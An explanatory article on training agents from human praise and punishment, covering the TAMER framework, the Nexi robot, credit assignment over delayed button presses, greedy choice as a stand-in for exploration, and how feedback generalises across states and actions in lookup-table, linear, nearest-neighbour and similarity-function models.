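# Learning from human reward: how feedback generalises and how early punishment can stall a learner

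## What it means to train an agent by praise and punishment

Learning from human reward is a branch of machine learning in which a person, called the trainer, teaches an agent (a robot, or a program that acts on its own) by watching it and signalling approval or disapproval. Each signal is a number, positive for praise and negative for punishment, which the agent uses to decide what to do next. The trainer doesn't write code or control the agent directly. Researchers also call the method interactive shaping, after the way animal trainers reward behaviour that comes closer and closer to the desired trick.

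### A session with two buttons

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, describes how Knox taught several behaviours to Nexi, a wheeled robot at the MIT Media Lab. Nexi was on an open floor near an object that Knox could pick up and move. Every couple of seconds, it turned left, turned right, moved forward or stayed still. Knox trained it with a presentation remote, using one button to send +1 and another to send −1. In the behaviour called "go to", Nexi was supposed to turn to face the object, drive up to it and stop.

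At the start the robot has no basis for preferring any action, so it picks one at random and repeats it until the trainer presses a button. Suppose it turns right while the object is to its left, and the trainer presses −1. The robot now predicts less reward for turning right than for the other three actions when the object is in that position, so it switches to another action. If it turns left, the trainer presses +1 and the robot keeps turning left. Once the object is straight ahead, the trainer should press −1 for more turning and +1 for driving forward.

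In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, the *state* is the situation as the agent senses it. Nexi's state consists of only two numbers, the distance to the object in metres and the angle at which the object lies. An *action* is what the agent does during one time step, which for Nexi lasts 1.5 seconds when it drives or stands still and 2.5 seconds when it turns. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. *Reward* is the number the agent receives for what it did.

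An algorithm can also count rewards that lie further ahead. The *discount factor*, written γ and set somewhere from 0 to 1, fixes how much they count. If $R_0$ is the reward for the present step, $R_1$ for the next and so on, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ at 0.9, a +1 that lies ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to this sum. At 0.75 it adds about 0.06, and at 0 it adds nothing. An agent with a discount factor of 0 is *myopic*, meaning that it considers only the immediate reward. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed the earlier systems that learned from live trainers and found that all of them discounted future reward fairly heavily. Designers who program the reward themselves rarely set γ below 0.9, whereas most of the systems with human trainers had used values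 from 0.7 to 0.9. One used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away still shrank to about 0.13 of its size.

Nexi's discount factor was 0. The robot ran on TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework that learns to predict the trainer's reward and then takes the action with the highest prediction. Always choosing this way is called *greedy choice*. An agent that never takes an action that looks second best can't find out whether its prediction for that action was wrong. Most reinforcement learners therefore do some *exploration*, sometimes taking an action that does not look best in order to learn about it.

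Nexi had no mechanism for exploration. Knox and colleagues explain that almost all TAMER agents had been greedy because the trainer can punish the agent to make it try something different. A −1 is therefore both the trainer's judgement of what the robot just did and the trainer's main way of getting it to do something else.

### Programmed rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

Most reinforcement learning relies on a reward function that a programmer wrote beforehand, which assigns a fixed number to each state and action. Such functions are often sparse. In checkers, the reward is 0 until the game ends, and the learner has to work out from the final result which moves deserved credit. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, conjecture that human reward is different in kind because it reflects a move's long-term consequences. A person can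 punish a poor checkers move immediately, even though no piece has been lost, because she knows where it leads. If so, each press of the button already contains a judgment about the long run, and the agent can be myopic. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no experiment to test this.

Human reward covers fewer situations than a formula and is less consistent. A formula gives a value even for states that nobody has visited, while a trainer judges only the behaviour she sees. She may also ask for more as the agent improves, so that the same action earns +1 in the first minute and nothing in the tenth. But a formula can be hard to write. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), the paper that introduced the framework, gives driving as an example: the car should stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast, and it is not obvious how to combine these goals into one number. Where the right behaviour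 depends on one user's taste, a formula written in advance may miss it altogether.

A demonstration shows the learner the correct action. In ALVINN, an autonomous car from the 1980s, a person drove while a computer recorded camera images and the position of the steering wheel, and a neural network learned to map the images to steering positions. A demonstration gives the learner much more information than a reward does. When Nexi gets a −1 for turning right, the robot learns that one of four actions was bad but nothing about the other three, whereas a demonstrator would have shown it the left turn. But the demonstrator has to be able to do the task, which can be difficult or impossible. Flying a helicopter takes an expert, and many robots have more joints than anyone can steer through a simple interface. A trainer who gives rewards only needs to recognise good behaviour when it happens. Knox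 and his co-authors speculate in several papers that this takes less skill and effort than control does, which sounds plausible.

Demonstrations also leave gaps. A good driver seldom ends up in the ditch, so the record contains little about how to get out of one and nothing about how bad the alternatives would have been. A live trainer gives feedback in the states that the agent's own behaviour leads it into, including those it reaches by mistake.

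Comparisons are the form of human feedback behind today's chatbots. A person picks the better of two outputs from a language model, and an algorithm uses many such choices to fit a model that scores outputs. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note that this practice has become so common that people often treat "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as a synonym for learning from preferences. They consider it a very limited way to give feedback. The learner receives only a ranking, so if both outputs were dreadful, that information is lost.

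This difference matters a great deal for punishment, because human reward has a real zero, whereas the zero point of scores fitted to comparisons is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score in a model fitted to comparisons leaves its predicted choices unchanged, so an output can lose to another output but cannot receive a negative verdict. In Nexi's case, an action the trainer has never judged starts with a predicted reward of 0, so a single −1 puts the punished action below all the unjudged ones.

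### What the trainer wants and what the algorithm maximises

The trainer wants Nexi beside the object. Knox and Stone call this goal the *task objective*. The algorithm has no access to it and instead has a *learning objective*, which the designer defines in terms of reward, such as the sum of all future human reward. An agent can therefore be evaluated against each objective separately, and one that fully achieves the learning objective may still do badly at the task.

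Their example is a trainer who wants a robot to come to her. She rewards every action that fits this aim and withholds reward for the rest. To put numbers on it, suppose that each step toward her earns +1, any other step earns 0, and the round ends when the robot arrives. The robot is now one step away. If it finishes, it collects 1 and the round is over. If it steps back and then forward again, it collects 0 and then 1, and it stands where it stood before, with the same option open. Repeating this for ever is worth

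$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

which is more than 1 for any discount factor above about 0.62. At 0.75, a value that several of the early systems used, the back-and-forth is worth about 1.7 and arriving is worth 1. So the agent that maximises its learning objective never reaches the trainer. At a discount factor of 0 the choice is between 1 for the step forward and 0 for the step back, and the robot arrives.

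The numbers are only an illustration, and a real trainer would presumably stop praising the dance eventually. But the problem also occurred with real trainers. Knox and Stone call it "positive circuits" and attribute it to people's tendency to give more praise than punishment. Based on their experiments, they endorse myopic learning for tasks that end at a goal.

The trainer of a myopic agent has to make clear what is right at each corner, because the agent won't work out the route from a reward given only on arrival. Myopia also leaves a gap between the reward the agent predicts and the reward the trainer gives. A TAMER agent cannot know in advance what the trainer will press, so it maximises its own prediction of human reward, which can be wrong. The agent in the loop above predicts reward accurately but has an unhelpful objective. An agent with a sensible objective will also fail at the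 task if its predictions are mistaken, even though the reward it predicts is high.

### Cobot, Sophie and TAMER

One of the earliest systems trained this way was Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based chat world that dates from 1990. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, gave users two commands for training it, reward and punish, and also counted a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak punishment. From May to October 2000 Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative, such as proposing a topic or starting a word game, and 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments. Cobot clearly learned the tastes of its most active trainers. One of them liked a word game called a roll call so much that the policy for that user chose it with probability 0.99. Cobot's average reward nevertheless fell over those months, which in most experiments would mean that learning had failed.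 Isbell and colleagues attributed the fall partly to boredom and partly to satisfied users who stopped giving feedback. A few years later Thomaz and Breazeal (2005), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, had 18 people teach a simulated cook named Sophie to bake a cake, using a mouse-driven bar that ran from −1 to +1. Sophie also received programmed penalties of −0.04 for each state short of the goal and −1 for disasters such as eggs in the oven. Many players used the bar to indicate what Sophie should do next, so Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, changed the algorithm to accept such guidance and reported better learning. TAMER followed in 2008 and dropped the programmed reward, so that the trainer alone decided what counted as good. Knox and Stone tested it on Tetris, where the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Of the four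 self-taught programs in their comparison, one cleared 5 lines at that stage and the others none. Given 3,000 games, however, the strongest of the four reached 586,103 lines, so the human-trained agents learned faster at first but had a far lower peak performance.

When an agent learns quickly from the start, a few button presses can determine how it behaves, and the first few may be punishment. An untrained agent gets most things wrong, including some actions that will be right a moment later. For example, driving forward is a mistake while the object is behind the robot Nexi, but becomes the right action once the object is in front. The robot's designers pulled its predictions toward zero to prevent one or a few strongly negative rewards, early in training, from making Nexi avoid an action completely. Knox and colleagues give that as their reason but report no trial of the robot without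 the adjustment, so what a learner can lose when its first signals are negative still needs examining.

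## How an agent learns to predict its trainer's reward

A punishment's effect on a TAMER agent depends on how the agent turns a button press into a prediction. Knox and colleagues divide the version that ran on Nexi into three modules. A credit assigner matches each press to the recent behaviour it was about and labels that behaviour with a number. A supervised learner fits the reward model to these numbers, so that the model can predict the human reward for any state and action. An action selector then compares the predictions for the available actions and picks one. The cycle repeats at every time step. Once the trainer leaves, the agent can keep acting on the finished model.

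The *reward model*, written $\hat{R}_H(s,a)$, is the agent's learned prediction of the human reward for action $a$ in state $s$. A greedy agent takes the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \hat{R}_H(s,a)$$

where "arg max" stands for the action with the highest prediction. If Nexi predicts −0.5 for turning right, 0.3 for turning left and 0 for moving forward or staying still, it turns left.

### Why a discount factor of 0 leads to supervised learning

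Most reinforcement learners have to estimate more than the next reward. They learn an action value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the discounted sum of reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen. The term with γ makes learning hard because nobody can give the learner the correct value of $Q(s',a')$. The learner has to use its own current estimate, which changes whenever the policy does. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the reward has to pass back through many such estimates before it affects the first move.

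With γ at 0, that term disappears and $Q(s,a)$ equals $R(s,a)$. Each signal from the trainer is then a sample of the quantity the agent needs, so the agent can learn to predict it by supervised learning, which uses examples that include the answer. Programs learn to read handwritten digits this way, from images that people have labelled. Knox and Stone point out that designers can then draw on a larger body of research, including established tools for choosing a model.

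The drawback of myopia is that the agent's reward model can contain a policy but not a goal. An agent that values the distant future can learn from a reward as simple as −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and it can look for another route if its usual one is blocked. A myopic agent needs its trainer to teach it the detour.

### What TAMER assumes about the trainer

Supervised learning works only if the labels are right, and TAMER's labels come from a person pressing buttons. TAMER therefore assumes that the trainer considers a behaviour's long-term effects when she evaluates it, so that her signal contains her full judgement of it. It also assumes that the signal is delayed only by the time she takes to evaluate the behaviour and press a button.

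Mountain car, a standard test problem, shows how a myopic agent depends on its trainer's foresight. A simulated car starts between two steep hills and has to go back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one of them. The programmed reward is −1 per time step, whether the car is building up speed or wasting time. A trainer who understands the task can praise the car for driving away from the goal at the right moment. But a trainer who judges only by whether the car is getting closer will punish that necessary move, and a myopic agent will learn to avoid it because it doesn't weigh later success against the immediate punishment.

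The best evidence that trainers look ahead is indirect. In their 2009 position paper, Knox and colleagues say that TAMER's results in Tetris seem to support the idea. This support is fairly weak, because the results show that the feedback was good enough to teach the agent to play Tetris decently, but not what the trainers had in mind when they gave it.

If the signal is not a brief response to recent behaviour, the agent attaches it to the wrong behaviour. The signal can come late because the trainer cannot see what the agent is doing, or because the consequences take a while to appear. It can also come too early. Knox and colleagues give the example of a dog staring at a cupcake. Its owner shouts "No!" because she objects to the bite she expects next, but an algorithm that applies feedback only to past behaviour would punish the staring. Thomaz and Breazeal had already seen similar early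 feedback with the simulated cook Sophie, when 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that Sophie was facing but had not yet touched. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012), Knox, Breazeal and Stone gave the trainer two extra buttons for feedback on intentions, to separate it from feedback on past actions.

Feedback given at the right moment can also be credited to the wrong action or state. When Nexi switched actions, the change took a while to become visible, so the trainer thought the new action had started later than it had. Knox and colleagues chose the lengths of the robot's time steps so that each action was visible for long enough to judge. The most common cause of failed sessions was a mismatch between the state the trainer saw and the state the robot acted on. Cameras tracked the object that Nexi was supposed to respond to, and when the object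 moved out of their range, the robot kept acting on its last known position. The trainer could see where the object really was and judged the robot's actions by that position. The team added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

### Dividing one press among several actions

Credit assignment was simple for the first Tetris agent. Each time step was long enough for the trainer to watch one piece being placed and respond before the next placement was over, so each signal applied to a single action. The only complication was a one-step lag, which meant the agent could repeat a bad move once before the punishment for it took effect.

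In many tasks the actions come much faster. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, report from experience that several seconds between time steps are enough for a trainer to label each action, while several time steps per second are too many. For fast tasks they use a probability density $f$, which describes how long after an event the trainer's signal is likely to arrive. A time step that began $t_2$ seconds before the press and ended $t_1$ seconds before it gets the share

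$$c = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} f(x)\,dx$$

This is the estimated probability that the trainer was responding to that step. The shares of all the recent steps add up to 1.

The shape of $f$ comes from psychology. In 1984 William Hockley measured how long people take to search a display and press a button, a task similar to a trainer's. Almost nobody responds within the first 0.2 or 0.3 seconds. Responses then rise quickly to a peak and tail off slowly. Knox and his co-authors proposed a gamma distribution, which has this shape, but in their experiments they often used a uniform distribution, in which every delay within a range is equally likely. The range was 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in mountain car and 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for Nexi.

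Suppose Nexi is turning right, switches to turning left at second 9.5, and receives a +1 at second 10.0. A delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds means the trainer was responding to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8. Nexi spent half of that 0.6-second window turning right and half turning left, so each action gets a label of +0.5. If the switch had come at 9.7, the right turn would have received about +0.83 and the left turn about +0.17.

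Each label starts at 0, and every signal adds its value multiplied by the share, so several presses can contribute to one label. If the trainer in the example presses +1 again at second 10.2, the new window runs from 9.4 to 10.0, which adds about 0.17 to the right turn and 0.83 to the left turn. The labels are now about +0.67 and +1.33. A trainer with only two buttons can therefore express strong approval by pressing repeatedly. In later experiments, Knox and Stone told participants that the rate of feedback determined its strength.

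Punishment is divided in the same way. Suppose the agent turns right, which is wrong, and then left, which is correct. The trainer, reacting to the right turn, presses −1 at second 10.0, and each turn gets −0.5. The algorithm cannot distinguish this case from one in which she disliked both turns. Knox and Stone acknowledge that their assumption of a single target for each signal will sometimes be wrong, but expect the effects to be small because the credit is spread over recent events anyway. This seems reasonable for an agent that receives many signals about each action, but when an action has received only one, there are no others yet to average out the error.

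The later, full version of TAMER, which Knox set out in his dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), gives each time step its own label. The 2009 version averaged the descriptions of the candidate steps, weighted by their shares, and treated the result as one training example with a reward of +1. With the linear model used at the time, the two predictions only had to average +1, so predicting +2 for one turn and 0 for the other would have fitted the signal perfectly. The full version pulls each prediction toward +0.5.

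Designers also have to decide how an agent should treat a step without a signal from the trainer. The early agents learned nothing from such steps, because the trainer might have looked away or stopped training, satisfied with the result. In some later experiments, Knox and Stone updated the model at every step, even without a signal. An action that gets no signal is then labelled 0, so if the agent repeats an action that was earlier punished or praised and gets no signal, the effect of the earlier feedback weakens.

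### From labels to predictions

Each labelled example consists of a state, an action and a number. The agent can use any regression method that predicts the number from the state and action and can learn from one example at a time. For Tetris and mountain car, Knox and Stone used a linear model. It describes the state and action by a list of numbers called features, $f_1, f_2, \dots$, and gives each feature a weight. The prediction is the weighted sum. For an example with label $h$, the learner changes each weight by

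$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(h - \hat{R}_H)\,f_i$$

The step size α controls how far a single example moves the prediction. If α is 0.2, the only active feature has the value 1, and the current prediction is 0, then feedback of −1 lowers the prediction to −0.2. A second −1 lowers it to −0.36. This rule gives recent feedback more weight than old feedback, which suits a trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves.

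After only a few presses, the predictions may still be far from the trainer's actual rewards. For a greedy agent this doesn't matter as long as they are in the right order:

$$\hat{R}_H(s,a_1) > \hat{R}_H(s,a_2) \iff R_H(s,a_1) > R_H(s,a_2)$$

where $R_H$ is the reward that the trainer would really give. A model that predicts 0.02 for the best action and 0.01 for the next best chooses correctly even if the trainer would give +1 and −1. But a tiny error in the wrong place can reverse the choice.

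The model has to predict reward from both the state and the action. Knox and colleagues tried a model that used only the state and saw "no appreciable learning", though they give no figures. Their explanation is that a trainer would have to get the agent to rank every state correctly against every other, which is very hard even in a small task. When the model includes actions, the trainer only has to get the agent to predict the most reward for the best action in each state.

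The choice of regression method also determines how far a press affects predictions for situations the trainer has never judged. Designers have tried methods ranging from averaging over similar examples, as on Nexi, to the deep neural network in *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017).

### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people trained the first Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. They watched the game on a screen and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval, without knowing what the agent could sense or how it learned. The agent chose where each piece should end up, and a subroutine took care of the movements. It described the board by 22 numbers, among them the ten column heights, the height of the tallest column, the nine differences between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes. Each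 trainer practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone analysed the third. The table compares the agents' average with results that the researchers collected for programs that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines at game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
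| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The table makes the early lead of the human-trained agents look somewhat clearer than it was. Another version of the relational learner reached about 42 lines by the third game, but its developers rejected it because it had lost its skill by the fifth and ended up worse than random play. Knox and Stone also mention that policy iteration began with hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines per game, which is hard to reconcile with the "about 0" in their table.

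Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve further, so most agents played with a fixed policy from the sixth game on. An agent cleared 809 lines in one such game, but the researchers attributed this to luck with the pieces. They suspect the agents' peak performance was low because the agents updated their weights a little at a time with a constant step size, a method that had also held back other Tetris learners. The features were adequate, since some programs with much higher peaks used the same kind of linear model. Another possible cause is that a linear model can represent an excellent policy but not the reward function of a trainer who wants that policy.

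An average can include agents that hardly learned at all without showing it. Knox and Stone report a later Tetris study in which 27 people trained agents under ordinary conditions, using an algorithm from the same TAMER family. Eight of them, or about three in ten, trained agents that could not clear even 10 lines per game.

Knox and Stone also tested the method on mountain car, where the car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too often for anyone to label individual actions. The 0.4-second window covered between two and three time steps. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, where an episode was one attempt to reach the top. Knox and Stone treated each person's first agent as practice and compared the combined results of the other two with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used the same kind of linear model but learned from the programmed reward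 of −1 per time step. They tuned one Sarsa agent to perform as well as possible over its first 3 episodes and another over 20.

The human-trained agents beat the 3-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They also beat the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. Because of that early lead, the human-trained agents collected more reward over the whole run. Their performance varied considerably with the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent. The researchers picked these groups by their results, so some of the gap between them is probably luck. Technical knowledge did not seem to help. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, but four people are too few for a firm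 conclusion.

Knox and Stone conclude from the two tasks that human-trained agents reach a good policy sooner, but that well-tuned autonomous learners eventually perform better, after many more trials. They suggest relying on the trainer early in learning and on the programmed reward for fine-tuning.

### Punishment in place of exploration

The agents in both experiments chose greedily. The TAMER framework also permits other ways of choosing, and Knox and Stone call it counterintuitive that greedy choice explored enough. They reason that a good trainer punishes any action she does not want in a given state, so the action's predicted reward eventually drops below that of another action, which the agent then tries. Four years later, Knox and colleagues gave the same reason why almost all TAMER agents until then had chosen greedily, writing that punishment moves the agent on to another action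 and so reduces the need for other kinds of exploration.

The argument assumes that the trainer will punish any action she does not want, and will keep punishing it until the model ranks another action higher. If she instead ignores bad behaviour and praises only what she likes, a greedy agent can keep repeating an action she wants replaced. Knox and colleagues claim only that punishment reduces the need for exploration, so punishment alone may not always be enough.

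Knox and Stone note that the agent needs an alternative to greedy choice if there are actions that the trainer doesn't know about or can't value. Suppose a mountain car trainer has only ever seen the car reach the top after four swings, and is happy with that. She has no reason to punish any of the swings, so the agent never finds out whether three would be enough. Neither of the two experiments compared a greedy TAMER agent with one that explored. Many of the greedy agents learned, which is the evidence that greedy choice is sufficient, but this gives little indication of how much more they might have learned by exploring.

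The number of punishments needed to make the agent switch actions depends on what it has already learned. One −1 is enough at the start of training, when every prediction is 0, but later it may take several. For example, earlier praise may have raised the prediction for one action to 0.8 while the others are at 0. If each signal moves the prediction a fifth of the way toward the new label, successive punishments lower it to 0.44, 0.15 and −0.08, and the agent switches after the third. It then chooses the action with the highest prediction among the others, so with Nexi's four actions a trainer may have to reject three before she sees the one she wants.

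## How feedback on one action in one state spreads to others

The punishments counted so far all occurred in a single state, but Nexi is almost never in exactly the same state twice. The object may lie 2 metres away at an angle of 10 degrees when the trainer presses −1, and 1.9 metres away at 11 degrees at the next time step. If the press changed the prediction for only the first pair of numbers, the robot would learn nothing about the second. A person can train a robot in one sitting only because each press also changes predictions for situations she has not judged.

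Researchers call this effect generalisation. *Generalisation across states* is the effect of feedback on predictions for the same action in other states. For example, a −1 for driving forward with the object behind Nexi might also lower the prediction for driving forward with the object at its side. *Generalisation across actions* is the effect of feedback on predictions for other actions. The same −1 may also lower the prediction for turning left.

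The trainer controls neither. Along with the regression method, the designer's description of states and actions fixes both, usually before the trainer arrives. Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that the learner should, for best results, generalise to all unseen states "and possibly actions". In 2014 Knox and Stone still offered good generalisation to unseen pairs of state and action as a conjecture. The agents in this table show how much the choice of model matters:

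| Model | Used for | Spread across states | Spread across actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Sophie, the simulated cook | None | None |
| Linear model over overlapping features | Mountain car | To states that share features | None if each action has its own weights |
| Nearest neighbours, one model per action | Nexi | To states near a judged one | None |
| Linear model over an action's effects | Tetris | To any state where an action has related effects | To any action with related effects |

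### From a lookup table to overlapping features

A lookup table has one entry for every pair of state and action, and each piece of feedback changes one entry. This works for a small simulated kitchen. But a Tetris board of 10 by 20 squares has more than $2^{200}$ states, so after judging a move on one board, a trainer would rarely see that board again.

In a linear model, the spread of a signal follows from the update rule. Write $x$ for the state and action that the trainer judged and $y$ for any other pair. A signal $h$ changes each weight $w_i$ by $\alpha\,(h-\hat{R}_H(x))\,f_i(x)$, so the prediction at $y$ changes by

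$$\Delta\hat{R}_H(y)=\sum_i \Delta w_i\, f_i(y)=\alpha\,\big(h-\hat{R}_H(x)\big)\sum_i f_i(x)\,f_i(y)$$

The last sum is the overlap between the features of the two pairs. The prediction at $y$ changes by the step size times the error at $x$ times this overlap, whether or not it was already correct. A lookup table is the special case where each pair has its own feature, so the overlap is 1 between a pair and itself and 0 between different pairs.

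For mountain car, Knox and Stone used features shaped like bell curves. Each has a centre somewhere in the car's two-dimensional state space, and its value falls as the car's state gets further from that centre. Two similar states activate many of the same features. To see what this does to a punishment, suppose that the overlap between two states at distance $d$ is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

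where the width $w$ (no relation to the weights $w_i$) sets how far feedback reaches. Let the step size be 1, let all predictions start at 0, and let the trainer press −1. The prediction in the punished state drops to −1. With $w=1$, the prediction for the same action falls by 0.61 at distance 1 and by 0.14 at distance 2. With $w=0.5$, it falls by 0.14 at distance 1 and by almost nothing (0.0003) at distance 2.

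Praise spreads in the same way and can undo a correct punishment. Suppose the action is wrong in the punished state but right at distance 1, and the trainer now gives +1 there. With $w=1$, that prediction has to rise from −0.61 to +1, an error of 1.61. About 61% of the rise carries back to the punished state, whose prediction goes from −1 to −0.03, almost cancelling the punishment. With $w=0.5$, the punished state would still be at −0.85. With $w=1$, the trainer needs three punishments and three praises in total, given alternately, to reach about the same value.

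The formula also covers actions. If each action has its own weights, actions share no features, and feedback on one doesn't affect the prediction for another. If actions do share features, punishing one also lowers the predictions for related ones. For example, a car might be able to push left hard, push left gently or push right, with an overlap of 0.8 between the two left pushes. A −1 for the hard push makes the predictions −1, −0.8 and 0, so a greedy agent pushes right next. This saves the trainer a press if both left pushes are wrong, but the agent skips the gentle push even if that was the one she wanted.

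Nearest-neighbour methods store the judged examples and predict the reward in a new state by averaging the labels of the most similar ones. Nexi used a modified version that kept separate examples for each action, so a −1 for driving forward had no effect on its predictions for turning. The range of states an example affects is not fixed, and in the plain version it depends on how many other examples there are. When an action has only one example, that example is the nearest to every state, so its label becomes the prediction everywhere. Each further example then takes over the prediction in some of those states.

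### The Tetris agent and the effects of its moves

Knox and Stone's Tetris agent represented each placement of a piece only by the change it would cause in the features of the board, not by a name or number. The agent computed the features before the move, computed them again with the piece in place and any full lines removed, and subtracted. These differences were the only input to the linear model, so feedback on one placement affected every placement, with any piece on any board, that changed some of the same features.

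A simplified case with two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, shows how far feedback can spread. The trainer punishes a move that adds one hole and raises the tallest column by one. With a step size of 0.1, both weights drop from 0 to −0.1. On another board, a move with a different piece that adds two holes and leaves the height unchanged now has a prediction of −0.2. A move that clears a line, adds no holes and lowers the tallest column by one has a prediction of +0.1, even though the trainer has not yet praised any move. The overlap between this move and the punished one is negative, so punishing the increase in height raised the prediction for a move that reduces it.

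This probably explains part of the agent's speed, since the trainers' judgements about holes and heights carried over to nearly every later move. The design has two drawbacks. First, the agent has to know what an action will do before taking it. This is easy in Tetris, where only the next piece is uncertain. For other tasks, Knox and Stone suggest that the agent could learn to predict the effects, and they expect small errors to do little harm because it looks only one step ahead. Second, two moves with the same effects always get the same prediction. A trainer may not mind a taller column on an almost empty board but strongly dislike one that nears the top, and this model cannot represent that difference.

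### Broad and narrow generalisation

Broad generalisation lets a trainer teach a large space with few signals. In the example with bell-shaped overlap, a press has at least half its full effect on states within a distance of about $1.18w$. Covering every state on a 10-by-10 map in this way would take at least 23 presses per action with $w=1$ and at least 92 with $w=0.5$, ignoring the weaker effects further out, which add up. Halving the width multiplies the number of presses by four in two dimensions, and by about a thousand if the state consists of ten numbers.

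A drawback is that punishment also spreads to states where the action is right. If the width covers both the angles at which Nexi should drive forward and those at which it should turn, a −1 for driving forward when it should turn also lowers the predicted reward for driving forward when that is right. A narrow width limits this, but the trainer then has to give feedback nearly everywhere, because the agent has no basis for its predictions where she has given none.

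As well as choosing a width, the designer has to define the distance between states. Nexi's state combines metres and degrees, so the designer must decide whether a metre is a bigger difference than a quarter turn. The right choice can also vary from state to state. A few centimetres make no difference when Nexi is far from the object, but close to it they can determine whether Nexi should drive on or stop.

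### Similarities written by programmers

The most detailed experiments on varying generalisation come from programs that learned from the score of a game. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues, in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018), asked people to write down which situations in a game are alike. The 51 participants were 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers. Each worked on a program that kept a lookup table of action values, and wrote a similarity function σ, which returns a number from 0 to 1 for any two pairs of state and action. After each experience with action $a$ in state $s$, the program changed the value of every similar pair $(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})$:

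$$Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})\leftarrow Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})+\alpha\,\sigma(s,a,\tilde{s},\tilde{a})\,\delta$$

Here δ is the error at the pair the program experienced. It includes the estimated value of the next state because the program counted future reward. Otherwise the formula is the linear model's, with a σ set by hand in place of the overlap. If σ is 0 between all different pairs, the formula reduces to that of an ordinary lookup table.

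Rosenfeld and colleagues state that the method still reaches the best policy under the usual conditions, even if σ never changes. That can't be true of every σ. In a task with one state and two actions, one good and one bad, if the similarity between the actions is 1, every update moves both values by the same amount, so values that start equal stay equal. If the similarity is below 1, the values can still separate, but they take longer to do so the closer σ is to 1.

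The participants mostly defined similarity in three ways. Some treated nearby positions as similar, with σ falling as the distance grew. Others used symmetry, so that an experience in the upper half of a football pitch also applied, in mirror image, to the lower half. The third way was to match actions by their results, much as the Tetris agent did. In the video game *Super Mario*, for example, walking right and running right both end in the gap.

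In the first experiment, 16 graduate students worked with a simple football game on an 8-by-8 grid, which has about 41,000 state-action pairs. In two sessions a week apart, each student had 45 minutes to write a similarity function and 45 minutes to write an abstraction, which merges several states into one. Another 16 students did the same for *Pursuit*, in which two predators chase a prey on a 20-by-20 grid with about 46 million pairs. The table gives the average results, where a higher percentage is better in football and fewer steps are better in Pursuit.

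| Method | Football, games won in training | Football, games won afterwards | Pursuit, steps in training | Pursuit, steps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lookup table | 60.8% | 72.5% | 144 | 36 |
| Merged states | 42.7% | 47.7% | 132 | 55 |
| Similarity function | 68.2% | 74.5% | 110 | 33 |

Merging did badly because later experience can't correct the generalisation. Once two states share an entry, the program can't learn that an action is right in one and wrong in the other. A similarity function also spreads early experience, but each state-action pair keeps its own entry. In football, all 16 students wrote a similarity function that beat their own abstraction. The similarity functions' lead over the plain table is less certain evidence that similarity helps, because Rosenfeld and colleagues mention that both of the students' programs received bonus rewards for moving in sensible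 directions, but mention none for the plain table. In Pursuit, which had no built-in bonus, 14 of the 16 similarity functions beat the plain table during training. Bonus rewards that the students wrote themselves did far better still, averaging 45 steps in training.

A bad similarity function can make a program worse than the plain table, as four of the 16 did in football. During training these four won 56.9% of games on average, against 60.8% for the table. After 1,000 games of training the gap was wider, at 61.5% against 72.5%. In Pursuit the failures were rarer but much worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that programs with flawed designs of any type scored between 4 and 120 times worse than the plain table. The averages in the table above almost certainly leave out the worst of these, because a single program 120 times worse than 36 steps would raise the mean of 16 programs to at least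 270.

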